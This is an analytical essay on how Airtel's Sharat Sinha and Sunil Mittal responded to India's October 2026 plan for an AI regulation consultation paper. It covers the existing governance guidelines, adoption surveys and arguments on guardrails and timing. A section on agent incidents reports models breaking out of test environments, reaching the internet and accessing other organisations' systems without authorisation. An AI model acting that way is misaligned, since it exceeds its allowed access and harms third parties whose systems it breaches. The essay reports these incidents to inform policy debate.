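# How Indian business responded to the government's October 2026 plan for an AI consultation paper

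## The planned consultation paper and the rules India already had

India has no law specifically about artificial intelligence (AI). Through 2025 the government held that India did not need one, because existing laws, non-binding guidelines and sector regulators could deal with the risks. On 8 October 2026 the minister for electronics and information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that the government would publish a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month, and that industry would have to take most of the responsibility for preventing harm. Within a week two leaders of the telecom group Airtel, Sharat Sinha and Sunil Mittal, had spoken in favour of safeguards, for different reasons. As of 6 December the government had not published the paper.

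A consultation paper is a government document that sets out issues and proposals and invites comments before officials draft any rules. It binds nobody, and the government can drop anything it proposed. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) is preparing this one and has been through a similar process before. A draft report on AI governance came out in January 2025. Abhishek Singh, who heads the government's IndiaAI Mission, said in Press Information Bureau's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025) that a second committee reviewed the public's comments and refined the draft. The final version, which has no legal force, appeared that November, ten months after the draft. A statute would presumably take longer, since Parliament has to pass it.

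### What Vaishnaw announced on 8 October

Vaishnaw announced the plan at the India launch of the World Bank's World Development Report 2026, which is about AI. He said the time had come for India to have a regulatory framework. *Government To Release AI Regulation Consultation Paper Within A Month* (2026), a Press Trust of India report carried by Rediff, quotes him as saying, "I'll request the department to come out with a regulation-focused consultation paper." His phrasing suggests that MeitY had not finished the paper, and perhaps had not started it, when he gave a date for its release.

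Vaishnaw called safety in the use of AI the most important subject, followed by deepfakes, which are realistic audio, images or video made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. He called deepfakes a "nuisance" and said that their quality was improving quickly, so that people believe them and act on them. The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026) gives the fullest list of the remaining subjects: cybersecurity, harm to users, psychological disorders, skills, and making sure that no section of society is left behind. Free Press Journal's *Govt Plans To Release Consultation Paper On AI Regulation Within A Month* reports that Vaishnaw linked AI to certain psychological disorders and indicated that the consultation would look into them.

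Legislators can write a duty about deepfakes or cybersecurity and attach a penalty to it. Skills and inclusion look more like matters for public spending, and it is hard to see what a company would have to do to comply with a rule on either. In the published accounts of the speech, Vaishnaw neither attached a specific duty to any item on the list nor defined the "human-first approach" that he wanted the paper to take. The nearest thing to a definition is probably the "People First" principle in the government's existing guidelines, under which humans should keep final control over AI systems as far as possible.

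Vaishnaw again said that AI needs a "techno-legal" solution because law alone cannot regulate it. He uses the term for a combination of legal duties and technical measures, such as software that detects deepfakes. *India adopts 'techno-legal' approach to regulate AI, minister says* (Patel, 2026) reported that in January he described pairing legislation with Indian-built tools to produce safeguards a court could accept as evidence. In the run-up to the AI summit that India hosted in February 2026, he contrasted the approach with that of countries which believe "a law will ensure safety", according to Zee Business' *India to take techno-legal path on AI, prioritise innovation over regulation*. He was then using the phrase to argue for holding back on law. In October he used it while promising to regulate, so companies could not have told from it how heavy the legal duties would be.

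The firms listening had another reason to pay attention, because the government also planned to buy AI products and services. In the same speech, Vaishnaw said it would draw up a panel of approved firms and startups to bid for AI work in government departments. He also put the government's demand for GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, at 10,000, with a first tender for 5,000. Companies that hoped to sell AI to the government also expected to be regulated by it, so business leaders who welcomed the plan may have had a commercial reason to do so, although this doesn't prove that any one of them was motivated by it.

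### The India AI Governance Guidelines

The government already had a framework for AI, the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), when it planned the consultation paper. MeitY's press release on the guidelines is dated 5 November 2025, and IANS covered the launch that day in *India AI Governance guidelines to ensure safe, inclusive tech adoption unveiled*. IANS's later report on the October speech, *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026), wrongly dated them to "earlier this year". The mistake may come from the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a government explainer of 15 February 2026 that described the guidelines as "releasing" at that month's summit. The official view that India needed no separate AI law was therefore eleven months old when Vaishnaw spoke.

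A committee chaired by Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, wrote the guidelines. Its members included government officials, a researcher from Microsoft Research India, a partner in the law firm Trilegal and a co-founder of the technology think tank iSPIRT. Business therefore helped write the existing framework well before it was consulted on a new one.

The committee adapted seven principles, which it called sutras, from an earlier report for the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank:

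- trust as the foundation
- people first
- innovation over restraint
- fairness and equity
- accountability
- systems that are understandable by design
- safety, resilience and sustainability

Most of these would fit in any country's AI policy. "Innovation over restraint" is more distinctive because it gives responsible innovation priority over caution, all else being equal. The rest of the document also tends to favour innovation. It recommends that sector regulators govern the uses of AI and that nobody regulate the underlying technology. Companies should first adopt voluntary codes and standards, some of which regulators may later make compulsory. Licences and mandatory approvals should be a last resort.

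The committee listed the risks of AI as malicious use, bias, failures of transparency, disruption from market concentration or geopolitics, loss of control over AI systems, and threats to national security. It proposed a national database of AI incidents, where organisations could report harm without fear of penalties. It also singled out AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions in other software, often with little supervision, because they might force a rethink of current approaches to governance. It wanted a human to be able to review or override the system in critical decisions, and automatic circuit breakers where machines act too fast for that, as in high-speed trading.

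The framework would rely on three bodies. A small, permanent AI Governance Group would coordinate policy across ministries and regulators, and a Technology and Policy Expert Committee would advise it. An AI Safety Institute would do research, test systems and draft standards. The government had already set up the institute, although IANS listed it among the proposals, and the drafting committee was asking for resources for it. Enforcement would stay with the sector regulators, so companies had little reason to expect inspections from any of the three bodies.

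The committee defined a techno-legal measure more exactly than the minister did, as a legal requirement built into a system's design so that the system complies automatically. Its example was an Indian scheme for sharing financial data, in which a digital token records a person's consent and the data moves only with that consent. The committee considered extending the scheme to the data that trains AI models, but acknowledged that privacy technology can make a model perform worse on some tests, and that controlling the training data does little about what people do with the model afterwards.

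The committee thought that existing law already covered many AI risks, but it listed a fair number of possible gaps. The most important for business is how the law classifies the companies that build and use AI. The Information Technology Act of 2000 has a broad category of "intermediary", a service that carries or hosts other people's content, which includes telecom operators, search engines and even cyber cafes. The committee was unsure how the category applies to a system that generates its own content. It wanted Parliament to amend the Act to clarify the roles and liabilities of developers, who build AI models, and deployers, who use them in their business or offer them to customers. One open point was safe harbour, the conditional protection of intermediaries from liability for their users' content.

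Other gaps were narrower. It was unclear how far developers may train models on publicly available personal data, and whether the rule that companies should use data only for the purpose they collected it for can work for AI. India's copyright exceptions probably do not cover much commercial training, and the committee leaned towards adding one for text and data mining, with protection for rights holders. It asked for experts to develop standards for proving where content came from, but noted that bad actors can get around watermarks. It also raised the problem that an AI model that reads medical scans could reveal the sex of a foetus, which India's law on prenatal diagnosis exists to prevent because of the country's history of sex selection.

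From all this the committee concluded that a separate AI law was "not needed given the current assessment of risks". The government had adopted a position that depended on that assessment, which could change. The committee's action plan listed new laws, in response to emerging risks and capabilities, among its long-term steps.

### The laws that already reach AI

Companies using AI in India were already subject to several laws. The Information Technology Act and the rules under it govern online platforms. Since February 2026, those rules have required platforms to take down AI-generated content within three hours of a court or competent authority flagging it, and the government has also proposed stricter labels for such content. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 covers the collection and processing of digital personal data, including its use in training models, though when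 the committee wrote in 2025 the Act was not yet in force because its rules were still pending. The criminal code, the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, can apply to a person who uses a deepfake to impersonate someone else.

Sector regulators add their own requirements. The Reserve Bank enforces norms on technology and risk for banks, as do the Securities and Exchange Board of India for the securities markets and the Insurance Regulatory and Development Authority for insurers. The committee also gave the telecom regulator a role in its framework. Airtel therefore already had a regulator and was covered by the Information Technology Act before it took a position on a new AI law. A startup selling an AI agent to small shops might have found it much harder to work out which of these rules applied to it.

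### From "no separate law" to a law

The government restated its position to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, on 19 December 2025. It said it could rely on existing laws and sector regulators and did not need a single law across sectors at that stage. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) compared that statement with Vaishnaw's remarks of October 2026 and said the government's stated position had changed. It had, but the change began months before those remarks.

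In June 2026 Vaishnaw said in an interview that he saw "a requirement for a new law", as exchange4media's *AI era may need a new rulebook, says Vaishnaw* reported. His reason was that the Information Technology Act dated from 2000, when the world of AI was very different. On 3 July S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, said the time had probably come to look at separate legislation. The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026) reported that he thought existing provisions had been adequate for the first concerns about deepfakes and synthetic content, but that an additional law might now be necessary. He would not say when one might come. Eight months earlier, at the launch of the guidelines, he had said the focus remained on "using existing legislation wherever possible".

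The age of the Information Technology Act cannot explain this turn by itself. The Act was already a quarter of a century old in November 2025, and the committee knew this, since it asked for an update. Under the committee's own reasoning, this turn required a change in the assessment of risk. *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* (Kumar, 2026) is consistent with that, as it linked Krishnan's remarks to evolving risks, including cyber threats. But in these statements, neither man cited a particular incident or study that had changed his mind.

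Vaishnaw's speech of 8 October did not make clear whether the government planned a new Act of Parliament or more rules under the existing Act. He spoke of a "framework" and of "regulations", and stressed that law alone would not be enough. His June interview had suggested a new Act, but the February changes on deepfakes made further rules just as plausible, and the ministry can issue rules much faster. The question was still unsettled when Sinha spoke on 11 October and Mittal on 14 October. Much of the debate they joined was about guardrails, or limits on what an AI system may do. The word can refer to technical limits that companies build into their products or to legal limits set by the state.

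Vaishnaw was clearer on 23 October, when he told the NDTV World Summit in New Delhi that the risks of AI now warranted a law and additional regulation, EconoTimes reported. He named banking, manufacturing, services, finance and insurance as sectors that were adopting AI rapidly, but set out no draft obligations for them. He said human oversight should extend across AI systems and their uses, and called on the countries with the strongest AI industries to agree on principles for evaluating the technology. The consultation paper, which two weeks earlier had been due within a month, was now due in the "coming weeks", with no date, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026).

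The one-month deadline passed in early November. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the paper was late and that the ministry's reason was developments in advanced AI models. The newspaper also mentioned global concerns over AI and encryption, but as context rather than as a second official reason. This account relies on that one report. If the ministry's stated reason is the real one, the paper may say more about the most capable models than the speech, which dwelt on deepfakes, suggested. It may equally be a polite explanation for missing a deadline that was never realistic.

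Indian business therefore made all its October responses before there was any text. Nobody had seen a definition, a penalty or a list of the companies a law would cover. An executive could support safeguards in general without knowing whether his own firm would pay for them, so that support committed him to little. The arguments behind it can still be good or bad. The first of the two, Sinha's, was that safeguards would pay for themselves.

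## Sharat Sinha's case that guardrails make AI more productive

Sharat Sinha is the chief executive of Airtel Business, the Airtel group's arm that sells to companies. He gave the Press Trust of India an interview, published on 11 October, three days after Vaishnaw's speech. Business Standard's *Guardrails key to unlocking AI gains for enterprises* (2026) gives the fullest account of it. Sinha called the planned consultation paper "a step in the right direction", but he talked mostly about how companies should install AI and much less about what the state should require of them.

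Sinha's main claim was that AI is like any other technology. He said a company will get "all the essential productivity gains" if it gives its AI agents the right guardrails and builds its enterprise architecture (the way its software, data and access rights fit together) so that the agents can work safely. He said Airtel was a heavy user of such tools, and he expected the methods for deploying them safely to change as the technology did.

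Sinha wanted regulation that enables infrastructure to "drive right business outcomes", so that people can use AI safely and the country becomes more productive. He said Airtel would take "a positive and active role", as it already did when regulators drew up specifications. He didn't explain what this regulation would contain. He might have meant easier rules for building data centres, or technical standards for the systems that agents run on, either of which a company that sells infrastructure could welcome.

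### The argument and its premises

Sinha was giving an opinion in an interview, so a reader has to supply most of the reasoning. It probably goes like this:

1. Companies hold back from using AI partly because they fear what could go wrong.
2. Guardrails reduce the chance of something going wrong, or limit the damage.
3. Companies that have guardrails will therefore use AI more and produce more.

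The conclusion also requires guardrails to do more good than harm. A bank could make an agent perfectly safe by never letting it do anything, but then it would gain nothing from the agent. Sinha's wording avoids this problem, because guardrails that made an agent useless would not be the "right" ones. That makes his claim hard to disagree with, but it doesn't address how to tell the right guardrails from the wrong ones, which companies and officials are likely to argue about.

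Guardrails could also raise output by catching mistakes that staff would otherwise spend hours fixing. A company would then get more out of the same agent even if its managers had never worried about AI, so this version of the argument doesn't need the first premise.

Sinha offered little evidence for the second premise, though it sounds obvious. Airtel has a record of blocking spam and fraud. *Airtel showcases AI solutions to Prime Minister at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) gives the company's count of more than 71 billion spam calls flagged since September 2024, and Rediff's *Airtel Business CEO Discusses AI Regulation And Productivity Gains* (2026) mentions a "dramatic decrease" in fraud on its networks. But in those cases Airtel was using AI to guard against people, which is a different job from guarding against an AI agent's mistakes. The news agency's article also mentioned warnings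 that existing safeguards were not keeping up with the most capable models.

### Whether support for technical guardrails is support for legal ones

Most of what Sinha described was technical. He gave no examples, but typical technical guardrails limit which files an agent can open or require a person to approve any payment it makes. A company can put these in place without any new law, so someone could agree with everything Sinha said about AI agents and still oppose an AI statute, on the grounds that companies already have good reason to protect themselves.

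Justifying legal guardrails as well as technical ones takes a further argument. One is that buyers can't easily tell whether a supplier's agent is safe, so a legal minimum would give them more confidence. Another is that a careful supplier may lose customers to a careless one that charges less. Sinha made neither argument in the published interview. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) calls voluntary standards a powerful starting point but warns that market forces alone may not be enough.

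A company can drop one of its own technical guardrails if it wastes time, but it can't drop a legal duty. Legal guardrails also differ in whom they protect, since much of Vaishnaw's list, including deepfakes and psychological disorders, concerned harm to the public. A rule on deepfakes might be well worth having even if it made no company more productive, but Sinha's argument gives no reason to adopt it.

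So his support for technical guardrails doesn't amount to support for legal ones. He did separately welcome the government's plan, but that is only mild support for regulation, since the plan was for a consultation.

Some older evidence suggests that companies in emerging markets wanted more from their governments. Economist Impact's *Ready, set, AI* (2024) surveyed 700 directors and senior managers in seven countries, including India, with support from G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. The National's *One in five businesses in emerging markets not ready for AI adoption* (2025), apparently reporting on the same survey, described regulatory uncertainty as a challenge and said that 28% of business leaders thought national policies did not support AI enough. A clear law might reduce the uncertainty, but managers who want more government support may be thinking of subsidies.

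### What holds Indian companies back

The World Bank has the most useful evidence on the first premise, because it paid for its own survey and doesn't sell AI products. Basu (2026), in *AI investment surges in India, but adoption stays low*, reported that 23.4% of Indian firms used AI, compared with 42.7% of American firms. Only 3.5% of Indian firms paid for AI software or subscriptions, compared with 23.1% in the United States. The Indian figures appear to come from a telephone survey that the World Bank (2026) ran in March and April 2026. It covered 1,355 registered establishments with five or more employees, and the Bank weighted the answers to represent such businesses nationwide.

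Indian firms were therefore holding back, as Sinha's argument requires, but their reasons fit it less well. According to Basu, firms saw room for improvement in infrastructure and education, and the Bank warned about skills, infrastructure and other barriers. Fear of harm may be among the "other barriers", but it was not prominent. In the World Bank's wider report, which covers many countries, firms gave lack of knowledge and high costs as their main reasons for not adopting AI. A small firm that doesn't know what AI could do for it is not holding back because guardrails are missing.

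Sinha's advice to build guardrails into an enterprise architecture would also be difficult for many small firms to follow. The Confederation of Indian Industry, a trade association, and the Indian School of Business found that 65.8% of the micro, small and medium enterprises they surveyed used AI tools but only 21% used customised software or systems for running the whole business, according to Business Standard's *Two-thirds of MSMEs use AI tools, but only 21% deploy biz software* (2026). Most of these firms therefore had very little architecture to build guardrails into. The 65.8% figure is far above the World Bank's, probably because the two studies sampled different firms and counted different things as use.

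Large companies were much further along. Deloitte's *Indian enterprises lead global peers in at-scale AI adoption across most functions* (2026) found that 40% of Indian respondents made significant or full use of AI, against about 28% worldwide. Dun & Bradstreet, which sells business data, found that every Indian organisation it surveyed had an AI project under way and none expected to cut its spending. It identified data as the main constraint, with only 4% of organisations saying they thought their data was fully ready for AI at scale. IANS's *Indian Firms Boost AI, Only 4% Data Ready* (2026), which covered the findings, did not give a sample size.

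Other sellers named different obstacles. ServiceNow sells software that connects a company's systems and manages work across them. In its survey, 74% of Indian enterprises said their data most needed strengthening and 56% cited the difficulty of connecting old systems, according to IANS's *India's enterprise AI investment surges 119 pc but governance lags* (2026), which again gave no sample size. Executives of Coursera, which sells training, said skills gaps could limit the gains, according to Business Today's *Indian enterprises are spending on AI, but workforce skills lag* (2026). Each of these companies found an obstacle that its own products help to remove. They may all be right, since a company can have both bad data and untrained staff, but their surveys are poor evidence about which obstacle matters most.

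Sanjeev Krishan, who chairs PwC India, came closer to Sinha's view. He told Business Standard (*Over 80% Indian firms yet to see AI gains*, 2026) that more than 80% of enterprises had yet to see real gains from AI. He blamed cost, the difficulty of changing how people work, and a lack of "full conviction" that AI could solve their problems at scale. He also said that data security and safety had become a primary concern in the past few months. PwC sells advice on AI, and Krishan was speaking after the launch of a lab where it shows AI to clients. Dun & Bradstreet found measurable returns at far more organisations, 73%, but 50% saw them only in pockets of the business. The other 23% had broad or strong returns, which is close to Krishan's estimate that fewer than 20% had seen real gains.

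The evidence supports Sinha more strongly on how far companies let AI act alone. In ServiceNow's survey, 54% of organisations were deploying AI agents but only 11% had moved to autonomous workflows, and a lack of trust could explain part of that gap. Kyndryl, an IT services company, found that only 28% of Indian organisations fully trusted systems that work without human oversight, according to Prokerala's *Nearly 25 pc Indian firms feel workforce ready for AI* (2026). However, 84% in the same survey expected agents to make material decisions within a year, so many were planning to use agents despite not fully trusting them.

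Many companies had gone ahead without guardrails. Only 22% of the organisations in ServiceNow's survey had processes for testing, auditing and assessing risk. If all these percentages describe the same group, at least 32% were deploying agents without such processes. Buyers also seemed to be in a hurry. The consultancy EY surveyed more than 200 Indian business leaders in 2025, and 91% said speed of deployment was the biggest factor in their buying decisions, according to its report *The AIdea of India*.

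By contrast, a poll of more than 3,400 people worldwide by ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and govern IT systems, fits Sinha's argument. In India, 49% of organisations had a formal, comprehensive AI policy, against 38% globally, and 35% of respondents said that returns had met or exceeded expectations, against 22% globally, according to Gujarat Samachar's *86% Indian employees use AI, but ROI and governance lag* (2026). But this is a single comparison, and India differs from the world in many other ways.

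The first premise therefore seems to hold best for large companies that already have AI agents and hesitate to let them work unsupervised. It applies much less to the majority of Indian firms, which don't use AI.

### A worked example

Even a company with no fear of AI might gain from guardrails if they catch enough mistakes to justify the checking they involve. The following invented figures illustrate this.

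Suppose an agent handles 10,000 customer requests a month and saves 10 minutes of staff time on each, or 1,667 hours in all. Without checks, 1% of requests go wrong, and each mistake takes five hours to fix. A person takes five minutes to review a request. Reviewing a tenth of the requests cuts the error rate to 0.2%, and reviewing all of them cuts it to 0.1%.

| Requests reviewed | Hours spent reviewing | Mistakes left | Hours spent fixing them | Net hours saved |
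|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 500 | 1,167 |
| One in ten | 83 | 20 | 100 | 1,483 |
| All | 833 | 10 | 50 | 783 |

(Hours are rounded, so a row can appear to be out by one.)

The light check raises the net saving by more than a quarter. The full check catches more mistakes but takes so much time that the company would do better with no checks. The claim that guardrails make AI more productive therefore holds for the light check but not the full one.

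The light check works only because the company picks the right tenth of requests to review, perhaps large refunds rather than routine questions. Checking a random tenth would catch at most about 10 of the 100 mistakes. The company would then save no more than 1,133 hours, less than it would save without checking.

The result also depends on how long mistakes take to fix. If each one took more than about nine hours, reviewing everything would beat reviewing nothing. Above 75 hours, it would also beat the light check. Mistakes at a hospital or a bank might well take that long to fix, while those at a shop answering questions about delivery times probably wouldn't.

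A regulator could easily inspect whether a person reviews every automated decision, but in this example that requirement would reduce the company's gain by about a third compared with no checks. Requiring checks in proportion to the possible harm would preserve more of the gain, but an inspector would then have to judge whether the company had picked the right requests to check. The example also assumes that the company bears the losses from its agent's mistakes. If customers bore them instead, the company would save the most time by checking nothing.

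### What Airtel Business sells

Sinha's company, Airtel, stood to gain if businesses took his advice. He told the news agency that AI adoption would increase demand for digital infrastructure, including guardrails, cybersecurity, cloud services, data centres and connectivity. Airtel expected cloud, cybersecurity and connectivity to be among its sources of growth over the next three years, and he said its cybersecurity business was already growing rapidly.

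The rest of the group was investing in the same direction. Two days before the interview, Business Standard's *Must have tariff hikes at the right time* (2026) reported that Airtel planned to expand its data centre capacity to one gigawatt. Business Standard's *From bicycle parts to satellites* (2026) reported that Sunil Mittal outlined plans in November to expand further into AI and cloud services. The group had plenty of room to grow. Bharti Airtel (2026) told investors in May that its Indian business outside mobile, which probably includes more than Airtel Business, brought in 13% of revenue.

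Regulation can create demand for such services. When IBM (2025) announced a cloud partnership with Airtel, it said the service would help Indian companies meet data residency requirements, which are rules on where they must keep their data. Airtel might be able to sell similar help in complying with a law on AI.

Airtel may also find new rules easier to live with than a startup would. Sinha said in Fierce Network's *Airtel Biz CEO says telcos need new skills* that telecom companies are used to a "highly-regulated environment". He meant this as a handicap in selling to businesses, but a company that already has lawyers and compliance staff can comply with new rules more cheaply than one without them. Business Standard's *AI offers opportunity but needs safeguards, right governance* (2026) reported that the chairman of the telecom regulator, Anil Kumar Lahoti, had already stressed the need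 for safeguards, human oversight and accountability in AI in September.

None of this refutes his argument. Whether guardrails save a company more time than they take depends on error rates and review times, not on who makes the argument. A seller may also know from its customers what goes wrong. Airtel's interests are also mixed, because it uses AI heavily and would have to comply with any law that covered companies like it.

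Sinha's interest in selling guardrails is a reason to be careful where his argument rests on his word alone. As might be expected of a supplier, he talked more about their benefits than their drawbacks. Figures from Airtel's own use of AI agents, such as the hours saved and the hours spent on checking, could have helped his case, but the published interview contains none.

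## Sunil Mittal's case for regulating before an accident

On 14 October, three days after Sinha's interview appeared, Bharti Airtel chairman Sunil Mittal gave a different reason for safeguards. In the published accounts, he cited the dangers of AI and did not discuss productivity. He was speaking in New Delhi at the Bloomberg New Economy Forum, a meeting of business and political leaders that India was hosting for the first time, according to its organiser, Bloomberg New Economy (2026).

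### What Mittal called foolish

Mittal said that he didn't want to stifle AI or stop its growth, but that anybody would be "foolish" to suppose that "we can let it flow to a level" and turn to regulation only afterwards ("if an accident happens, then we'll think about it"). His claim was narrower than the headline of Business Standard's *AI shouldn't be stifled, but unchecked use will be 'foolish'* (2026) suggests, because he applied the word to the belief that regulation can wait, not to the unchecked use of AI itself.

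Mittal was talking about when to regulate AI, and his complaint would still apply if every firm in India had excellent checks on its own agents. The headline could instead describe a company that runs AI agents without checks, which was Sinha's subject. Rediff's *Bharti Airtel Chairman Calls For Urgent AI Regulation Before Accidents Occur* (2026), which carries the same Press Trust of India report, has a headline closer to what Mittal said.

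Taken literally, though, Mittal's statement was only a call to think about regulation now, which the government had already promised to do by planning a consultation. The news agency also paraphrased him as saying that the time to decide was now, which is a stronger demand. He didn't say what would count as an accident.

Mittal wanted early regulation because prominent technology founders had voiced concern, AI agents had behaved unpredictably or gone "rogue", and governments were struggling to keep pace. He described "a scrambling around the government corridors" as officials tried to work out how to protect the country while AI entered every part of life. So he was worried about national security as well as consumers. Vaishnaw's list of 8 October had touched on national security mainly through cybersecurity.

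### The warnings of September and October

Mittal named no founders in the published reports, but several had spoken in the previous five weeks. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, quit the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that can improve itself. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies should increase their models' capabilities more slowly. Amodei forecast that within six to 12 months AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). Elon Musk, who runs xAI, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, supported the call to slow down.

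Executives at Microsoft and Google talked more about control and rules. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said AI was not worth pursuing unless it helped humanity and stayed under human control (The Hitavada, *AI not worth pursuing unless it helps humanity*, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, thought companies should not create things they cannot control and should not assume that regulation is bad (Gao, *Microsoft AI chief says regulation is not a bad thing*, 2026). Google's James Manyika called AI too important not to regulate (Kanchwala, *'We Think This Technology Is Too Important Not to Regulate'*).

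The most specific proposals came from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, two days before Mittal spoke. He complained that AI faced lighter safety rules than milk. Revell (2026) reported that Smith wanted global regulation, including an emergency brake for developers (*Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk*). The Jerusalem Post reported that he also wanted a law requiring companies to write incident reports (*AI is less regulated than a carton of milk, Microsoft president warns*).

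Senior Indian politicians had noticed all this before Mittal spoke about it publicly. On 11 September the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, brought up the Anthropic researcher's resignation and asked whether his warning should be examined closely. Unless safeguards came quickly, she said, society at large would have to answer the question of AI "going rogue", which she called "an unsustainable distribution of risk". The Hitavada's *Nirmala urges AI guardrails, industry platform as technology goes global* (2026) also reported that she wanted closer scrutiny of higher-risk uses before and after deployment. Mittal therefore took little political risk when he said much the same a month later.

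It is unclear how much weight the founders' warnings deserve, because they know their unreleased models better than outsiders do but also have products and shares to sell. Business Standard's September editorial *Pacing the AI frontier* (2026) suspected that the calls for self-restraint were little more than "performative virtue signalling", and pointed to the roughly $320 billion in bonds that major AI companies had issued during the year. It doubted that the companies would hold back, but accepted that the risks were serious. If the editorial is right, rules from outside the industry are more necessary. Amodei's forecast can't be checked yet either, because it covers March to September 2027.

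### The incidents with AI agents

The incidents are better evidence than the forecasts because they have already happened. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its models had broken out of a closed testing environment, connected to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a code-sharing site for developers. In August Meta disclosed that one of its models had accidentally got onto the internet and exploited a weakness in another company's systems. In September Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. Lee's report includes all three companies' accounts.

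"Rogue" may be too dramatic a word for some of them. If a model is given the task of breaking into a practice system and breaks into a real one, it might be doing its task badly rather than defying anyone, though the result is much the same for the organisation whose system it breaks into.

These failures happened at developers during testing. Most Indian firms that use AI deploy it rather than develop it. A law requiring a bank in Mumbai to supervise its customer-service agent would not have stopped a test at an American laboratory from reaching the internet. The incidents therefore support Mittal's call for international rules more strongly than they support rules for Indian business in general.

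Mittal urged governments to act before an accident, but by October AI models had already broken into other companies' systems several times. He presumably meant something worse, with large losses or deaths. If so, the break-ins could serve as the warning he wanted governments to heed.

### The argument over timing

Mittal's remarks contain most of a familiar argument for early regulation. The harm from an accident could be severe and perhaps irreversible. People are adopting AI agents quickly, so there are more places where one could go wrong. A government that starts writing rules after an accident will leave people unprotected for the years it takes to finish them.

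India's record supports the point about time. The non-binding AI guidelines took ten months to go from draft to final version, and the data protection Act of 2023 was still not in force two years after Parliament passed it. If the consultation paper had appeared on time in early November, and officials had worked as fast as they did on the guidelines, they would have finished in September 2027, just as the period in Amodei's forecast ends. Parliament would still have had to pass a law. Anyone who accepts that forecast should probably want something faster than a statute.

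The usual reply is that early rules may target the wrong risks. David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that governments can easily change a technology's course while it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, changing it has become slow and expensive. Mittal was stressing the difficulty of acting late, but his opponents can argue that governments don't yet know which harms to prevent.

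Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance of an accident that would cost $1 billion, and that early rules would cost business $20 million. The expected loss is $100 million, so the rules are worth having if they remove more than a fifth of the risk. If the accident would cost $100 billion, they need to remove only 0.2% of it, which is why people who fear the worst accidents will accept clumsy regulation. But a rule on labelling deepfakes does nothing to reduce the risk that an agent will break into a bank, however large that risk is. Mittal's reasons all concerned how likely or how bad an accident might be. He did not address the subject of the objection, which is how much of the danger a rule would remove.

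Indian officials have had mixed success at predicting the risks of AI. In 2025 the guidelines committee singled out AI agents and listed loss of control among the dangers, which looks prescient after the Hugging Face breach. Vaishnaw, speaking after the breach, still focused on deepfakes. If developments in advanced models did delay the paper, then what needed regulating had changed within two months, before anyone had drafted a rule.

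Some measures depend less on predicting the right risk. A duty to report incidents, like the one Smith proposed, would let a regulator learn what was going wrong without anyone having to predict it. A power to order a company to switch off a dangerous system would work against more than one kind of failure, though only if the regulator hears of the danger in time and the company can still switch the system off. Parliament could also write a review date into the law, so that a rule aimed at the wrong risk doesn't last for decades. These measures would answer much of the objection but not all of it, because someone still has to define an incident, and a definition that fits today's agents may not fit later ones.

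### What "not stifling" AI rules out

Mittal said he didn't want to stop the growth of AI, which presumably rules out a ban or an indefinite halt to development. Legislators can learn little else from this, since almost everyone in the debate says they don't want to stifle AI. The published reports don't mention any specific rule that Mittal supported or opposed.

It is less clear whether this rules out the slowdown that Amodei wanted. Mittal cited the founders' concern but didn't endorse their remedy. A slowdown at the most advanced laboratories would leave Indian companies free to use existing models. Airtel, which Sinha described as a heavy user of AI, would probably lose less than the companies that build the models. Mittal could accept such a slowdown and still truthfully say that he was not stifling AI in India.

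Few people would call a duty to report incidents stifling, but a startup might well say that about waiting months for a regulator to approve its AI system before anyone may use it. The guidelines committee wanted to require such approvals only as a last resort. Mittal didn't mention them in the published reports, but the industry he held up as a model depends on them.

### The comparison with aviation

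Mittal said that an AI system must be part of a global system. He pointed out that aviation has an international framework for allocating slots and operating flights between countries, whatever country an aircraft comes from. He thought the same logic should apply to AI systems from China, the United States or anywhere else, and said that the conversation about this was "not happening at the pace it should".

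Mittal attributed the aviation example to Prime Minister Narendra Modi, who had addressed the forum the day before. Two newspaper accounts of that speech don't mention the example, but they may well have left it out. The Hitavada's *India grows ‘with the world, not at anyone’s cost’* (2026) reported that Modi called for cooperation on AI and said "beyond power to compete lies power to collaborate". Dowerah's *‘Things That Once Connected The World Are Now Turning Into Weapons’* quoted a gloomier passage, in which Modi listed technology among the things that had become "tools for pressure and dominance".

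Modi had wanted international rules for some time, so Mittal was asking for something the Indian government already favoured. At the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, Modi urged countries to form a pact on AI with clear lines of accountability, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Indian PM Seeks Global AI Pact at G20*. In February 2026 he proposed a trusted global framework for data and transparent "glass box" safety rules, as recorded in the Indian Prime Minister's Office's *PM’s remarks in Leaders’ Plenary Session during the India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

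#### Who runs the aviation system

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets safety standards for international aviation, but no single body runs the whole system. ICAO is a United Nations agency that governments created under a convention they signed in Chicago in 1944. A country that doesn't follow one of the standards is supposed to tell ICAO how its practice differs. ICAO audits countries, but it can't fine an airline or ground an aircraft.

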